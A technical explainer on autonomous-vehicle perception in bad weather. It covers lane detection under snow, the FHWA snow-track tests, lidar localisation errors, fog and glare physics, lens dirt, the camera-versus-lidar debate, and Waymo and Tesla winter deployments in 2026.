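At places like exits, the map is a better guide than the tracks, because the clearest tracks lead where most drivers went, which may not be where this passenger is going. Following the tracks is more dangerous on quiet two-way roads, where drivers often keep away from the hidden edges and leave a single pair of tracks down the middle. Two cars driving towards each other in those tracks at 50 km/h each will close a 200-metre gap in about seven seconds.

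Averaging the two paths is a poor compromise because the result may lie in neither set of lanes. A planner can instead use each source for a different purpose: the map to choose the road and which side of it to use, the sensors to find where there is room, and the traffic to set the exact position within that space. Rajamani noted that researchers had hardly studied driving by pseudo-lanes because the main companies had concentrated on good weather. Waymo has since said that its software draws inferences from other road users in winter, but it gave no measurements of how well this works.

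### Finding hidden lines from roadside posts

Objects that stand above the snow can also show where the lanes are. Rural roads in Germany have white posts a metre tall along both sides, about 30 metres apart, and national standards fix their distance from the lane. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) presents software that detects these posts and calculates where the painted lines must be.

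Take two successive posts on the same side of the road, at positions $P_0$ and $P_3$. The software joins them with a cubic Bézier curve, the same type that some lane detectors use. It calculates the two points that set the curve's shape, $P_1$ and $P_2$, from the direction of the road at each post:

$$P_1 = P_0 + \alpha\,T_0, \qquad P_2 = P_3 - \beta\,T_1$$

Here $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the directions of the road at the two posts, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are each about a third of the curve's length. Each new curve starts where the last one ended and heads in the same direction, so the joined line has no kinks.

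The posts stand half a metre outside the edge lines, so the software shifts the curve inwards by that amount to find the edge line. It then shifts the curve another 3.5 metres, the width of one lane, to find the centre line. The software can calculate the number of lanes from the distance between posts on opposite sides. If the posts are 8 metres apart, the road is 7 metres wide between the edge lines, which is enough for two lanes. The software can also extend the line up to 10 metres past the last post it detects, but longer extensions caused large errors.

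Existing lane datasets had almost no snow-covered roads, so Gamerdinger and colleagues generated 80,000 labelled frames in the driving simulator CARLA, with 20,000 for summer and 20,000 for each of three snow levels. At the low level, the lines are still visible. At the medium level, the snow has wheel tracks and covers part of the edge lines. At the high level, it completely hides the lines and the asphalt. Half the frames at each snow level include posts.

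The comparison used ordinary lane detectors, such as SCNN and UFLD, and several networks for finding posts. The first number in each cell of the table is 3D accuracy, which measures how much of the lane the system places within 10 centimetres of its correct position on the road. The second is a safety score from 0 to 1, which also depends on whether the system detects the lane far enough ahead for the car's speed.

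| Training and test frames | SCNN, lane lines | UFLD, lane lines | Faster R-CNN, posts by camera | PV-RCNN, posts by lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, tested in summer | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.82 |
| Summer, tested in high snow | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.74 / 0.90 |
| Winter, tested in low snow | 0.06 / 0.99 | 0.18 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 0.98 | 0.62 / 0.91 |
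| Winter, tested in medium snow | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.26 / 0.99 | 0.59 / 0.97 | 0.52 / 0.90 |
| Winter, tested in high snow | 0.28 / 0.98 | 0.14 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.91 |

After training only on summer frames, SCNN and the camera-based post detector both failed completely in high snow. Snow removes the contrast between the white posts and the green verge. The lidar version still worked because it detects posts by their shape, which snow on the ground changes much less. Oddly, the same lidar network had scored only 0.15 for 3D accuracy in summer.

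UFLD had a safety score of 0.94 in high snow, although it had never trained on snow. Every road in that dataset has two lanes of the same width, and Gamerdinger and colleagues think the network had learned this from the summer frames. It could then draw two standard lanes on any road it recognised. If so, the good score depends on the snowy roads having the same lane layout as the training roads.

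The winter results support the same conclusion. On high-snow frames without posts, SCNN still placed 85 per cent of its lane points within 5 pixels of the correct position. With no lines or posts in view, it must have inferred the lanes from the general shape of the road. That would be much less reliable where a lane ends or a snowbank narrows the road.

Posts gave much better 3D accuracy than lane lines at every level of snow, but hidden markings don't explain the whole difference. In low snow the lines are visible, and SCNN's accuracy in the image was 92 per cent, the same as in summer, but its 3D accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.06. Some of the gap may come from how the ordinary detectors' output was converted into positions on the road.

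The ordinary detectors scored slightly better on safety in most tests because they detect the road farther ahead. When posts are 30 metres apart, the software often finds only the next one. On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car takes about 49 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so a car relying on the next post may need to slow down.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested only in a simulator, on rural roads with standard dimensions. They describe an 80:10:10 split of the frames for training, testing and validation, but no separation by road, so the networks may have done better because they had seen the same roads in training. On real roads, deep snow can bury posts and ploughs can knock them over. City streets and many rural roads outside central Europe have no posts. Merges also complicate the lane count, because halfway along the taper the distance between opposite posts gives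 two and a half lanes. The team expects only a small error at the end of a merging lane, but reports no separate score for merges.

### The US government's tests on real snow

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) commissioned tests on a closed track with real snow. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, by Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, compared two cars without naming their makers. One was a production car with driver assistance, eight cameras, a forward radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors. The other was a prototype with lidar, two cameras, three radars and an HD map, and it followed a path that engineers had programmed in advance.

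The tests ran from 28 January to 3 March 2021, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*. The snow was typically 8 to 15 centimetres deep. For some runs, the team drove a car up and down the track to make wheel ruts. For others, a plough cleared a strip about its own width but left the lane markings covered. Each car did seven runs of each task, and on dry road it completed all of them.

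| Task and surface | Camera-based production car | Lidar-and-map prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane, wheel ruts | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Keep lane, ploughed strip | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Keep lane, ice | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Change lane between rutted lanes | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Change from clear lane to rutted lane | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Cross junction into wheel ruts | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Cross junction with patchy slush | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
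| Cross junction, ruts throughout | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

In 21 of the production car's 42 failures, its automatic steering would not switch on because it could not detect the lane markings, which left the human driver in charge. In the other 21, the steering was already on when the car reached the snow or slush, and the car left its intended path. These failures are more dangerous, and they are the kind a driver would encounter on a road that the plough has only partly cleared.

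At one junction, the production car steered around a ridge of snow and drifted into the neighbouring lane. It also braked from 25 to 9 mph in the middle of the junction and then sped up again. Boyapati and colleagues judged that avoiding the ridge was sensible, since the car had little ground clearance, but that the drift was potentially dangerous.

The same car had no trouble in the ploughed strip, although the lane markings there were covered too. It was probably following the edges of the cleared strip, which happened to match the lane. Its behaviour on ice supports this explanation. It began to wander where a ploughed side road met the lane, apparently because the software took the wider cleared area for a wider lane. Plough edges are a useful guide only if the plough driver kept to the lane. The Center for Transportation Studies' *Autonomous vehicles* describes a separate University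 of Minnesota project on whether winter maintenance will need to change because automated vehicles rely on lane markings that snow can hide.

Boyapati and colleagues attribute the prototype's advantage to its lidar and map, but the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the other differences between the cars. The prototype followed a fixed path, so it never had to work out where the lane went, and it drove through the ruts at only 15 mph. At junctions it turned left while the production car went straight on. There was no other traffic, so the tests didn't cover the conflict between mapped lanes and the lanes that drivers make.

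With only seven runs, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to nearly 60 per cent. The production car's record in ruts is much harder to attribute to chance, but its software dates from early 2021. An earlier federal round used five cars. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) reports that rain and ice still affected systems with radar and cameras, though less consistently than they affected the one that used vision alone.

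### Locating the car when the ground is white

All four of the prototype's failures came from losing its position on the map. Satellite positioning alone could not have prevented this. CollisionWeek's *Ford conducts first snow tests of autonomous vehicles* (2016) reported that GPS was accurate only to several yards, while a few inches matter for staying in a lane.

Lidar can provide the missing precision by comparing the car's surroundings with a stored three-dimensional map. Buildings, walls and sign poles stand above the snow, so they are still available when the road surface is not. A common method looks for the position $\mathbf{t}$ and heading $\theta$ that minimise

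$$E(\mathbf{t}, \theta) = \sum_i \left\lVert R_\theta\, q_i + \mathbf{t} - m_i \right\rVert^2$$

where $q_i$ is a point measured from the car, $R_\theta$ rotates it to match the map's orientation, and $m_i$ is the nearest point on the map. Once the software has the car's position, it can look up the hidden lane lines.

Snowbanks upset this calculation because the map doesn't contain them. Suppose a bank stands one metre in front of a garden wall, and the software matches points on the bank to points on the wall. If a fifth of the points come from the bank and the rest match perfectly, the sideways error $z$ minimises

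$$0.8\,z^2 + 0.2\,(z-1)^2$$

which gives $z = 0.2$. The software places the car 20 centimetres too close to the wall, and the car steers that much too far towards the middle of the road. If half the points come from the bank, the error is 50 centimetres.

Software can discard points that fit the map badly, and this works well as long as most points are correct. When snowbanks line both sides of a street and hide the lower walls, false points may outnumber correct ones, and the software may then discard the correct ones. Using only points well above the ground helps in a city, but open country may have little at that height to match.

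A match can also fail outright. In the run where the prototype left its lane in the ruts, it was about 5 feet (1.5 metres) from the planned path, but its software calculated that it was more than 80 feet (24 metres) away. The tests did not establish whether changes in the snow caused the error. A second source of position data could have revealed it, because a car at 15 mph needs more than three seconds to cover 24 metres. Boyapati and colleagues recommended adding such a source.

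Lidar maps are also expensive. Rajamani describes engineers scanning the roads, labelling street signs, traffic lights and buildings by hand, and then keeping the map up to date, so companies often map only a city centre or a particular route. Limited coverage suits a driverless taxi service better than a carmaker whose customers may drive anywhere. The Minnesota group was working on simpler maps, combined with satellite positioning, lidar, cameras and motion sensors.

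### Planning a path the tyres can follow

A slippery surface also reduces the number of paths a car can follow. If $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, the tyres can push the car sideways with an acceleration of at most $\mu g$. For a smooth lane change of width $D$ at speed $v$, the shortest possible distance is about

$$s = v\,\sqrt{\frac{2\pi D}{\mu g}}$$

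At 80 km/h, a car needs at least 40 metres of road to move 3.5 metres sideways on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7. On packed snow with a coefficient of 0.2, it needs at least 74 metres, and more if it has to brake at the same time. The car therefore has to commit to a branch of a fork earlier on snow, even though snow makes the fork harder to detect.

Grip can also change which lane is best. The Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Automation Driving System (C-ADS) with Road Weather Management (RWM)* (2026) describes an automated car that receives a warning about black ice ahead. The car moves to another lane and slows to the advised speed, then returns to its original lane once past the ice. On a rutted road, a planner might likewise follow bare wheel tracks instead of the exact centre of the lane. Waymo says its cars reduce their speed, acceleration and braking when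 they detect less grip.

### What is on the road in winter 2026–27

In September 2026, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Denver, a city with regular snow. The service covers 60 square miles of the city, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo had more than 100 driverless taxis there by early December.

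On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that Waymo was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions, so it may not yet carry passengers over snow-covered streets without a driver. The company has said it will set rules for when its cars operate in each city according to local conditions. It had just suspended its San Francisco service because of forecast rain and flooding, and it may well do the same in Denver when snow is heavy.

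Waymo's snow programme is several years old. By October 2025, the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. That is equivalent to less than a thousandth of its driverless mileage, which then exceeded 100 million miles. The following winter it tested in more cities. Hunt (2026), in PhillyVoice, describes company footage of a car on a lightly dusted, freshly ploughed street in Philadelphia and of harder conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit. Waymo told Hunt that its cars could already identify snowbanks and drive around them, but it was still working on where to pick up and drop off passengers when snow was in the way.

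Waymo has kept people behind the wheel in recent snow tests. In April 2026, it tried its newest system on snowy streets in Truckee, California, with a human safety driver in the car, according to KUNR's *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification* (2026). In November it took two vehicle models to Fairbanks, Alaska, for heavy-snow testing with a specialist at the wheel. A local transport planner quoted in RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026) listed snow ridges and markings that are hard to see through ice among the difficulties there.

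Waymo says its new Denver fleet has a cleaning system to keep snow and ice off the sensors (KUNC, *Waymo has arrived in Denver*, 2026). Cleaning the sensors doesn't clear snow from the lane markings, and none of these company statements includes a failure rate on snow. Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told KUNC "we'll see" when asked whether the cars would be safer than human drivers in Denver's bad weather and roadworks.

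The measured safety results come from cities where snow seldom settles on the streets. CBS News cites an IIHS study in which Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. In Denver, police had responded to four minor crashes involving Waymo cars by the time officials briefed a city council committee after the September launch, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Waymo was not at fault in any of them, and four crashes are too few to learn much about how the cars handle snow.

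Detroit may allow a comparison of Waymo's sensors and maps with Tesla's cameras. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reports that Waymo began testing cars downtown in October with nobody at the wheel. Tesla followed in early November with about two dozen Cybercabs, its purpose-built taxis. They had temporary steering wheels and human test drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*. Neither company had announced when public rides would start.

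Tesla runs taxis without a supervising driver elsewhere. Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at a wild fix for Robotaxi's biggest weather problem* (2026) lists San Antonio, which opened on 9 November, as the eighth city. The others it names are Austin, Houston, Miami and Tampa, where snow is rare. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) presents the Detroit tests as a trial of Tesla's bet that cameras alone can make large fleets affordable. For now, the Detroit cars have people ready to take over, so the results will depend on how often they have to. Others can judge those results only if Tesla publishes that figure.

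Amazon's driverless taxi company, Zoox, is at an earlier stage. It is spending a few months this winter collecting data in Denver with a small fleet of manually driven vehicles, without passengers, according to CBS News' *Autonomous vehicle company Zoox training technology in Denver*. The company has no plans to offer rides there for now.

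## Fog, glare, falling snow and dirty lenses: when the sensors receive less information

Unlike snow on the ground, which hides the road itself, fog, glare, falling snow and dirt on a lens degrade the car's view of it. The car can therefore fail to detect a freshly painted lane line even though nothing covers the paint.

A degraded image can cause errors in two ways. Sometimes the information is missing: if a road with a lane line and a road without one would produce the same pixel values, no amount of training lets a network tell them apart, and it can at best output whatever was usual in its training data. In other cases the line is still in the image but looks fainter, greyer or more blurred than the lines in the training data. A network can learn to find such lines from enough examples.

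### What training can recover

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HG-Lane*, measured how much training helps lane detection. They used an image generator to turn clear daytime photographs into snow, rain, fog, night and dusk scenes, keeping the lane lines in place so that the original labels still applied. They then trained a lane detector called CLRNet on the generated images and tested it on 1,000 real photographs, 200 for each condition. The table gives F1 scores. A predicted line counts as correct if it and the real line, each drawn 30 pixels wide, share at least half of their combined area.

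| Real photographs | Trained on original photographs, mostly sunny | Trained on generated weather and lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 35.4 | 55.7 |
| Rain | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| Fog | 50.0 | 65.6 |
| Night | 22.5 | 60.0 |
| Dusk | 20.8 | 69.3 |

Scores rose by 38 points at night and 49 at dusk, so the photographs must already have contained much of what the original detector missed. The gains in snow and fog were smaller. Some of the remaining errors may come from missing information, but some probably come from differences between real and generated weather, because the same detector scored about 85 on generated snow and fog.

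Training on six times as many clear-weather photographs left the score on generated fog at 58 and lowered the score on generated night scenes from 70 to 63. Filters that remove haze or snowflakes before detection helped only slightly. The better of two defogging filters raised the score on real fog from 50.0 to 53.2, and the better of two snow filters raised the score on real snow from 35.4 to 37.2. A filter can't restore missing information, and Zhao and colleagues observed that the filtered images still differed from clear-weather ones.

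### How fog removes contrast

Fog droplets scatter light from the road away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it. A surface at distance $d$ then appears with brightness

$$I(d) = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

where $J$ is its brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ measures how dense the fog is. *RESBev* (2026) uses a scattering model of this type to add artificial fog to test images.

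A lane line and the asphalt beside it receive the same amount of added light, so it cancels out of the difference between them. That difference, the contrast, shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast is left, which gives

$$V = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} \approx \frac{3}{\beta}$$

When visibility is 100 metres, the extinction coefficient $\beta$ is 0.03 per metre. A car at 108 km/h covers 60 metres in two seconds, and an object that far ahead keeps only $e^{-1.8}$, or about 17 per cent, of its contrast.

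Whether 17 per cent is enough depends on the paint. In the earlier example, fresh paint was 40 percentage points brighter than the asphalt and a badly worn line only 10. At 60 metres in this fog, the differences are 6.6 and 1.7 points. If $C_0$ is the contrast in clear air and $\sigma$ is the random noise in a pixel, the line sinks into the noise at a distance of

$$d^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{C_0}{\sigma}$$

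With noise of one percentage point, this distance is 123 metres for the fresh line and 77 metres for the worn one. A better camera, or averaging over several pixels, lowers the noise, but halving the noise adds only 23 metres to either distance. When visibility is 50 metres, halving it adds less than 12 metres.

The same fog can therefore cause both kinds of error at different distances. Nearby lines are only paler than usual, and training can help a network find them, but lines farther away are missing from the image. A fork ahead disappears before the lines beside the car do, and the remaining view looks like an ordinary stretch of lane.

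Vehicles stay detectable for longer because they cover more pixels and carry lights. Cruise, a driverless taxi company that has since closed, reported in *Inclement weather* that its cameras still detected headlights and stop signs reasonably well on rainy or foggy nights.

### Glare

Each pixel in a camera can register only a limited amount of light during an exposure. When a low sun or its reflection in a wet road exceeds that limit, paint and asphalt both appear pure white, so the lane marking disappears. *RESBev* imitates strong light by multiplying the brightness of every pixel by up to 2.2. At 2.2, every value above 116 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 becomes 255, so white paint at 200 and pale concrete at 130 look identical.

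Real glare is less uniform. It wipes out one part of the image, and light scattered inside the lens brightens the surrounding area. Lines there lose contrast but may still be recoverable.

A shorter exposure keeps bright areas below the sensor's limit but obscures detail in the shadows with noise, so a camera may need to combine several exposures. Raw sensor data can also preserve differences in brightness that are lost in conversion to an ordinary image. In early 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted an image reconstructed from photon counts and argued that the company's cars can see at night and in strong glare, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. One image doesn't show how reliably this works, and raw data can't recover differences in brightness where the sensor has reached its limit.

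Reflections and glare can also make a driving system detect objects that aren't there. Cruise found that the system could mistake large puddles reflecting other objects for obstacles in the car's path, and that headlight glare on wet roads could also cause false detections.

### Spray, dust and falling snow

Spray and dust reduce contrast much as fog does, but in patches that change from one second to the next. The spray behind a lorry can hide the lane lines beside it while the rest of the road stays clear. Spray can also look like a solid object. Cruise's cars at first detected the plumes of water behind moving vehicles as objects, so the company trained its software on recordings of rainy roads and large amounts of simulated splashes until it could filter them out. Training can address this kind of problem because the sensors do pick up the plume, and the software can learn to recognise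 it.

Falling snow covers many small parts of an image. *RobustSpring* (2025) tested networks that estimate how each point in a scene moves from one image to the next, which can help software judge distance. Its simulated snow covered about 60 per cent of the pixels and its rain about 90 per cent, because raindrops leave longer streaks. The flakes also made the estimates for the background around them less accurate, and at least three-quarters of the error in snow came from pixels that no flake covered.

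Combining several frames helps because snowflakes move. If they hid a random 60 per cent of the pixels in each frame, a given point would be hidden in five consecutive frames only about 8 per cent of the time. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) compared two versions of a mapping network under eight kinds of image corruption. The version that used earlier frames kept an average of 56 per cent of its clear-image score, compared with 47 per cent for the version without them.

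### Drops, salt and ice on the lens

A snowflake in the air hides a point for a frame or two, but mud on a lens blocks the same part of every image until something removes it. The car's movement helps a little, because nearby road shifts across the image and may reappear from behind the mud. Distant road straight ahead stays in nearly the same pixels, so it can remain hidden.

*WoodScape* (2019) distinguishes opaque dirt, such as mud and dust, from transparent deposits, such as water and ice. However, water can also block parts of the image completely. The front camera usually sits behind the windscreen, while the cameras around the car are exposed to the weather. Salt spray dries to a whitish film that scatters light and lowers contrast at every distance, especially when the sun shines on it.

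A water drop bends and blurs the light passing through it. In an example from *Let's Get Dirty* (2019), a network still detected a bus behind a drop but did much worse at marking the road surface there. A bus is large enough to remain recognisable when blurred. A lane line 100 metres away is about a pixel and a half wide, and a blur that spreads it over 15 pixels cuts its contrast to a tenth.

*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) tests how dirt affects planning by overlaying images of dirt from a real camera on the pictures in a harder version of the NAVSIM benchmark. It also tests a version of the planner that receives stored street-level photographs of the next 100 metres of its route.

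| Condition of the images | Planner's score | Score with stored photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Mild mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Heavy mud lowered the original planner's score by 53 per cent and that of the planner with photographs by 33 per cent. Frost lowered the two scores almost equally, by 23 and 22 per cent. The photographs replace some of the missing information with knowledge of the place. They can show a stop sign that the mud hides from the cameras, but not a cyclist who is there today. Löwens and colleagues found the same limit when they replaced a planner's cameras with stored image features.

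Cleaning the lens removes the cause of the problem. Cruise fitted its cars with air jets and washers that started when a learned detector classified a camera as degraded, and Waymo uses heating elements as well.

### Losing a camera

Most measurements of this damage come from benchmarks that artificially corrupt a standard set of recordings. For example, *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 types of camera degradation at five levels to 10 clean clips, producing 600 corrupted ones. Each corrupted frame lines up pixel for pixel with a clean one, so any difference in a network's output must come from the corruption.

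The simplest corruption is to remove a camera. In *SafeMap*, Hao, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this to MapTR, a six-camera mapping network, and compared it with their own version, which they had trained with a randomly chosen camera missing so that it learned to estimate the missing view's features from the other five.

| Missing camera | MapTR (mAP) | SafeMap (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 52.5 |
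| Front | 31.3 | 42.4 |
| Front left | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| Front right | 44.2 | 49.4 |
| Rear | 28.5 | 40.5 |
| Rear left | 45.8 | 50.5 |
| Rear right | 46.1 | 50.9 |

Losing the rear camera lowered the score most because the score covers 30 metres of road behind the car as well as 30 metres ahead. Losing the front camera is far more serious for a car driving forwards than this comparison suggests.

Overlap between neighbouring camera views may explain only part of SafeMap's smaller losses of accuracy. These tests used the original nuScenes split, in which the training and evaluation data share locations, so the network may have filled in part of the missing view with roads it memorised in training.

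### Corrupting several sensors

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six object detectors and four mapping networks that combine cameras with lidar. It applied 16 types of corruption, most of which affected both sensors. Simulated snow lowered the mapping networks' scores the most, from between 62.5 and 74.3 on clean data to between 19 and 24.

The same tests simulated fog with visibility of 300, 150 and 50 metres. The object detectors still performed well at 300 and 150 metres, but their scores dropped sharply at 50. Loss of contrast may explain the drop. According to the fog formula, an object 30 metres away keeps 74 per cent of its contrast when visibility is 300 metres, 55 per cent at 150 and 17 per cent at 50.

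A high score on clean data did not guarantee robustness. HIMap scored highest of the mapping networks on clean data but kept 50 per cent of its score on average across the corruptions, while MapTR, which scored lower on clean data, kept 56 per cent.

The 2025 survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* reports better results from combining sensors. BEVDet, a camera-only detector, fell to a score of 3.3 with noisy images and 11.6 with blurred ones, while detectors that use both cameras and lidar, such as BEVFusion, lost less than 10 per cent. In MSC-Bench, however, BEVFusion kept only 55 per cent of its score on average. A second sensor helps most when the corruption does not affect it.

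### Artificial and real weather

Artificial fog often leaves out the effect of distance. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) combines a standard fog filter with grey masks of 10, 30 or 50 per cent. A uniform 50 per cent mask halves the contrast everywhere. Real fog with 100 metres of visibility leaves 74 per cent of the contrast at 10 metres and 5 per cent at 100 metres. A network that relies on distant lane lines can therefore do well with the mask but fail in real fog, which hides them.

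In simulation, lidar accuracy falls steadily as snow gets heavier. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* found that every lidar-only mapping network lost more than 80 per cent of its score in simulated snow. But *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five networks on recordings from real snowstorms in Michigan and Canada, and found that they detected cars better as the snowfall grew heavier.

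Snowflakes did interfere with detection in the Michigan recordings. They made up as much as 28 per cent of the lidar points, and filtering them out improved detection by 6.7 per cent on average. But even after filtering, the scores still rose with snowfall, because cars in heavier snow returned more laser points. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a car makes it larger and scatters laser light in all directions, whereas polished paint reflects much of the light away from the sensor. Simulators usually add falling snow without putting any on the cars.

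This explanation is a hypothesis, and the result does not mean that snow is good for lidar. The researchers could not compare the same cars with and without snow, and they tested only car detection. Snow on a car may make the car easier to detect, but snow on a lane line makes the line harder to detect.

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that many camera and lidar benchmarks also run offline. Like other open-loop tests, they therefore miss errors that build up as the car drives.

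### The case for cameras alone

Tesla had already removed radar from its cars when it dropped ultrasonic sensors in 2022, leaving only cameras. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to DonanımHaber.

Waymo's chief executive says that cameras alone are not enough for fully autonomous driving, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. People drive by sight, using signs, lights and lane markings designed for human eyes, but they still crash in fog and glare, so matching human sight would not eliminate those crashes.

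Cost is a stronger argument, because every extra sensor raises the price of every car and gives the company another part to clean, calibrate and repair. A cheaper system can go into more cars, which can record more roads and kinds of weather. If performance depends on how closely a scene resembles the training data, recordings from a large fleet may improve it more than adding lidar to a small fleet would.

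Musk also argued in 2025 that disagreements between sensors make lidar and radar a danger to safety. Experiments in real bad weather partly support this, because adding a sensor made the results worse, but that sensor was the camera. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used K-Radar, a set of camera, lidar and radar recordings made in fog, rain, sleet and snow. When weather completely blocked the camera, adding it to a lidar-and-radar detector called L4DR lowered the score from 59.0 to 55.6, and adding it to another detector, 3D-LRF, lowered the score from 38.8 to 25.4.

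Better training removed nearly all of this loss. Park and colleagues labelled whole images as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked, and trained a network to estimate the reliability $R$ of each part of an image, from 0 to 1. The detector then multiplies the camera features there by

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)R$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.2, features from a completely unreliable area keep a fifth of their strength. When the camera was fully blocked, the two detectors now scored 59.0 and 38.4, about the same as without a camera. When the network learned its weights from detection errors alone, without the labels, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4.

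### The case for radar and lidar

Radar waves pass through fog because they are millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical droplet. Fog weakens lidar pulses on the way to the object and again on the way back, which multiplies the returning signal by roughly $e^{-2\beta d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the fog's extinction coefficient. With visibility of 100 metres, an echo from 60 metres away has less than 3 per cent of its clear-air strength. Lidar can still measure distance from a weak echo if the sensor can distinguish it from noise, but its range is shorter.

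The K-Radar results show how much each combination of sensors helps networks detect ordinary cars and locate them in a view from above.

| Network and sensors | Normal | Fog | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN, camera and radar | 39.9 | 66.3 | 32.4 | 57.4 | 40.4 |
| CRN, camera, radar and lidar | 71.1 | 87.1 | 44.3 | 74.8 | 49.1 |
| L4DR, radar and lidar | 76.8 | 89.7 | 59.3 | 80.9 | 53.8 |
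| L4DR, all three, no reliability estimate | 77.0 | 89.4 | 59.9 | 81.1 | 53.2 |
| L4DR, all three, with reliability estimate | 82.0 | 93.9 | 63.0 | 88.5 | 60.4 |

Adding lidar to CRN raised its score by 21 points in fog but only 9 in heavy snow. Adding cameras to L4DR with the reliability estimate raised its score by 4 points in fog and 7 in heavy snow. Comparing scores between weather columns is misleading because the recordings were made in different places and traffic. Every network in the table scored higher in fog than in normal weather, which can't be an effect of the fog. The table has no camera-only network, so it doesn't measure how far Tesla's camera-only approach falls short in the same weather.

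Extra sensors are a useful backup only if the network can work when the others fail. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* tested this with MapTR. A version with cameras and lidar scored 62.5 on clean data. Without its lidar data it scored 20.4, although a version trained with cameras alone scored 50.3. Without its camera data it scored 22.5, compared with 33.4 for a version trained with lidar alone. The network had learned to rely on both sensors, much as Shon and colleagues' network had learned to rely on an HD map.

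Radar does not detect painted lines, so when fog is too thick for cameras and lidar to pick up the markings, a car needs a stored map to know that a fork is coming.

The difference between cameras and lidar is clearer in darkness, because lidar supplies its own light. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk said in October 2026 that hard-to-see pets were limiting the night hours of Tesla's driverless taxis. The Austin service opened in 2025, running from 6 a.m. to midnight. Tesla later moved closing time to 10 p.m. and then to 11 p.m. Lambert argues that lidar and radar can handle such cases. They don't guarantee a good outcome, though, since a cat has ended up under a Waymo car.

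A camera-only car can compensate for poor visibility by slowing down. On a dry road, with one second to react, a car can stop within 60 metres from about 80 km/h, but it needs about 95 metres from 108 km/h. The car can choose the right speed only if its software can determine how far the cameras can see. NHTSA is investigating Tesla crashes in poor visibility in which the software may have failed to determine this.

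## Why systems fail to notice that they cannot see

A person driving into thick fog can tell that it hides the road ahead, but a neural network does the same arithmetic on every image and outputs a path whether the image shows grey fog or an open road. To slow down or call for help in time, a car also needs degradation detection, software that checks whether the sensors still have a clear enough view.

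### How a network can be confident and wrong

Take an invented network that estimates the probability of a vehicle ahead. It sums up everything vehicle-like in the image, such as tail lamps and the outline of a body, in one number, $v$, which is 0 for an empty road and 1 for a lorry in clear air. The probability is

$$p = \sigma(8v - 4)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network gives 98 per cent for the lorry and 2 per cent for the empty road. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a lorry 60 metres ahead keeps about 17 per cent of its contrast. If $v$ shrinks in proportion, the probability falls to 7 per cent, so the network is 93 per cent sure that the road is empty.

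In recordings made in clear weather, an image without vehicle features nearly always shows an empty road. The network learned that rule correctly, but the rule fails in fog.

More training on clear images can make the error worse. The usual loss for classifiers falls whenever the network gives the correct answer a higher probability. Training can therefore still lower the loss of a network that already gets every training image right by scaling up its weights, which changes none of its decisions on those images. If training doubles both numbers in the formula, the probability for the lorry rises to 99.97 per cent in clear air and drops to 0.5 per cent in fog.

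The probabilities of "vehicle" and "no vehicle" also must add up to 100 per cent, with no separate output for "can't tell". A planner trained with squared error gives even less information about its uncertainty, because it outputs a path with no probability attached.

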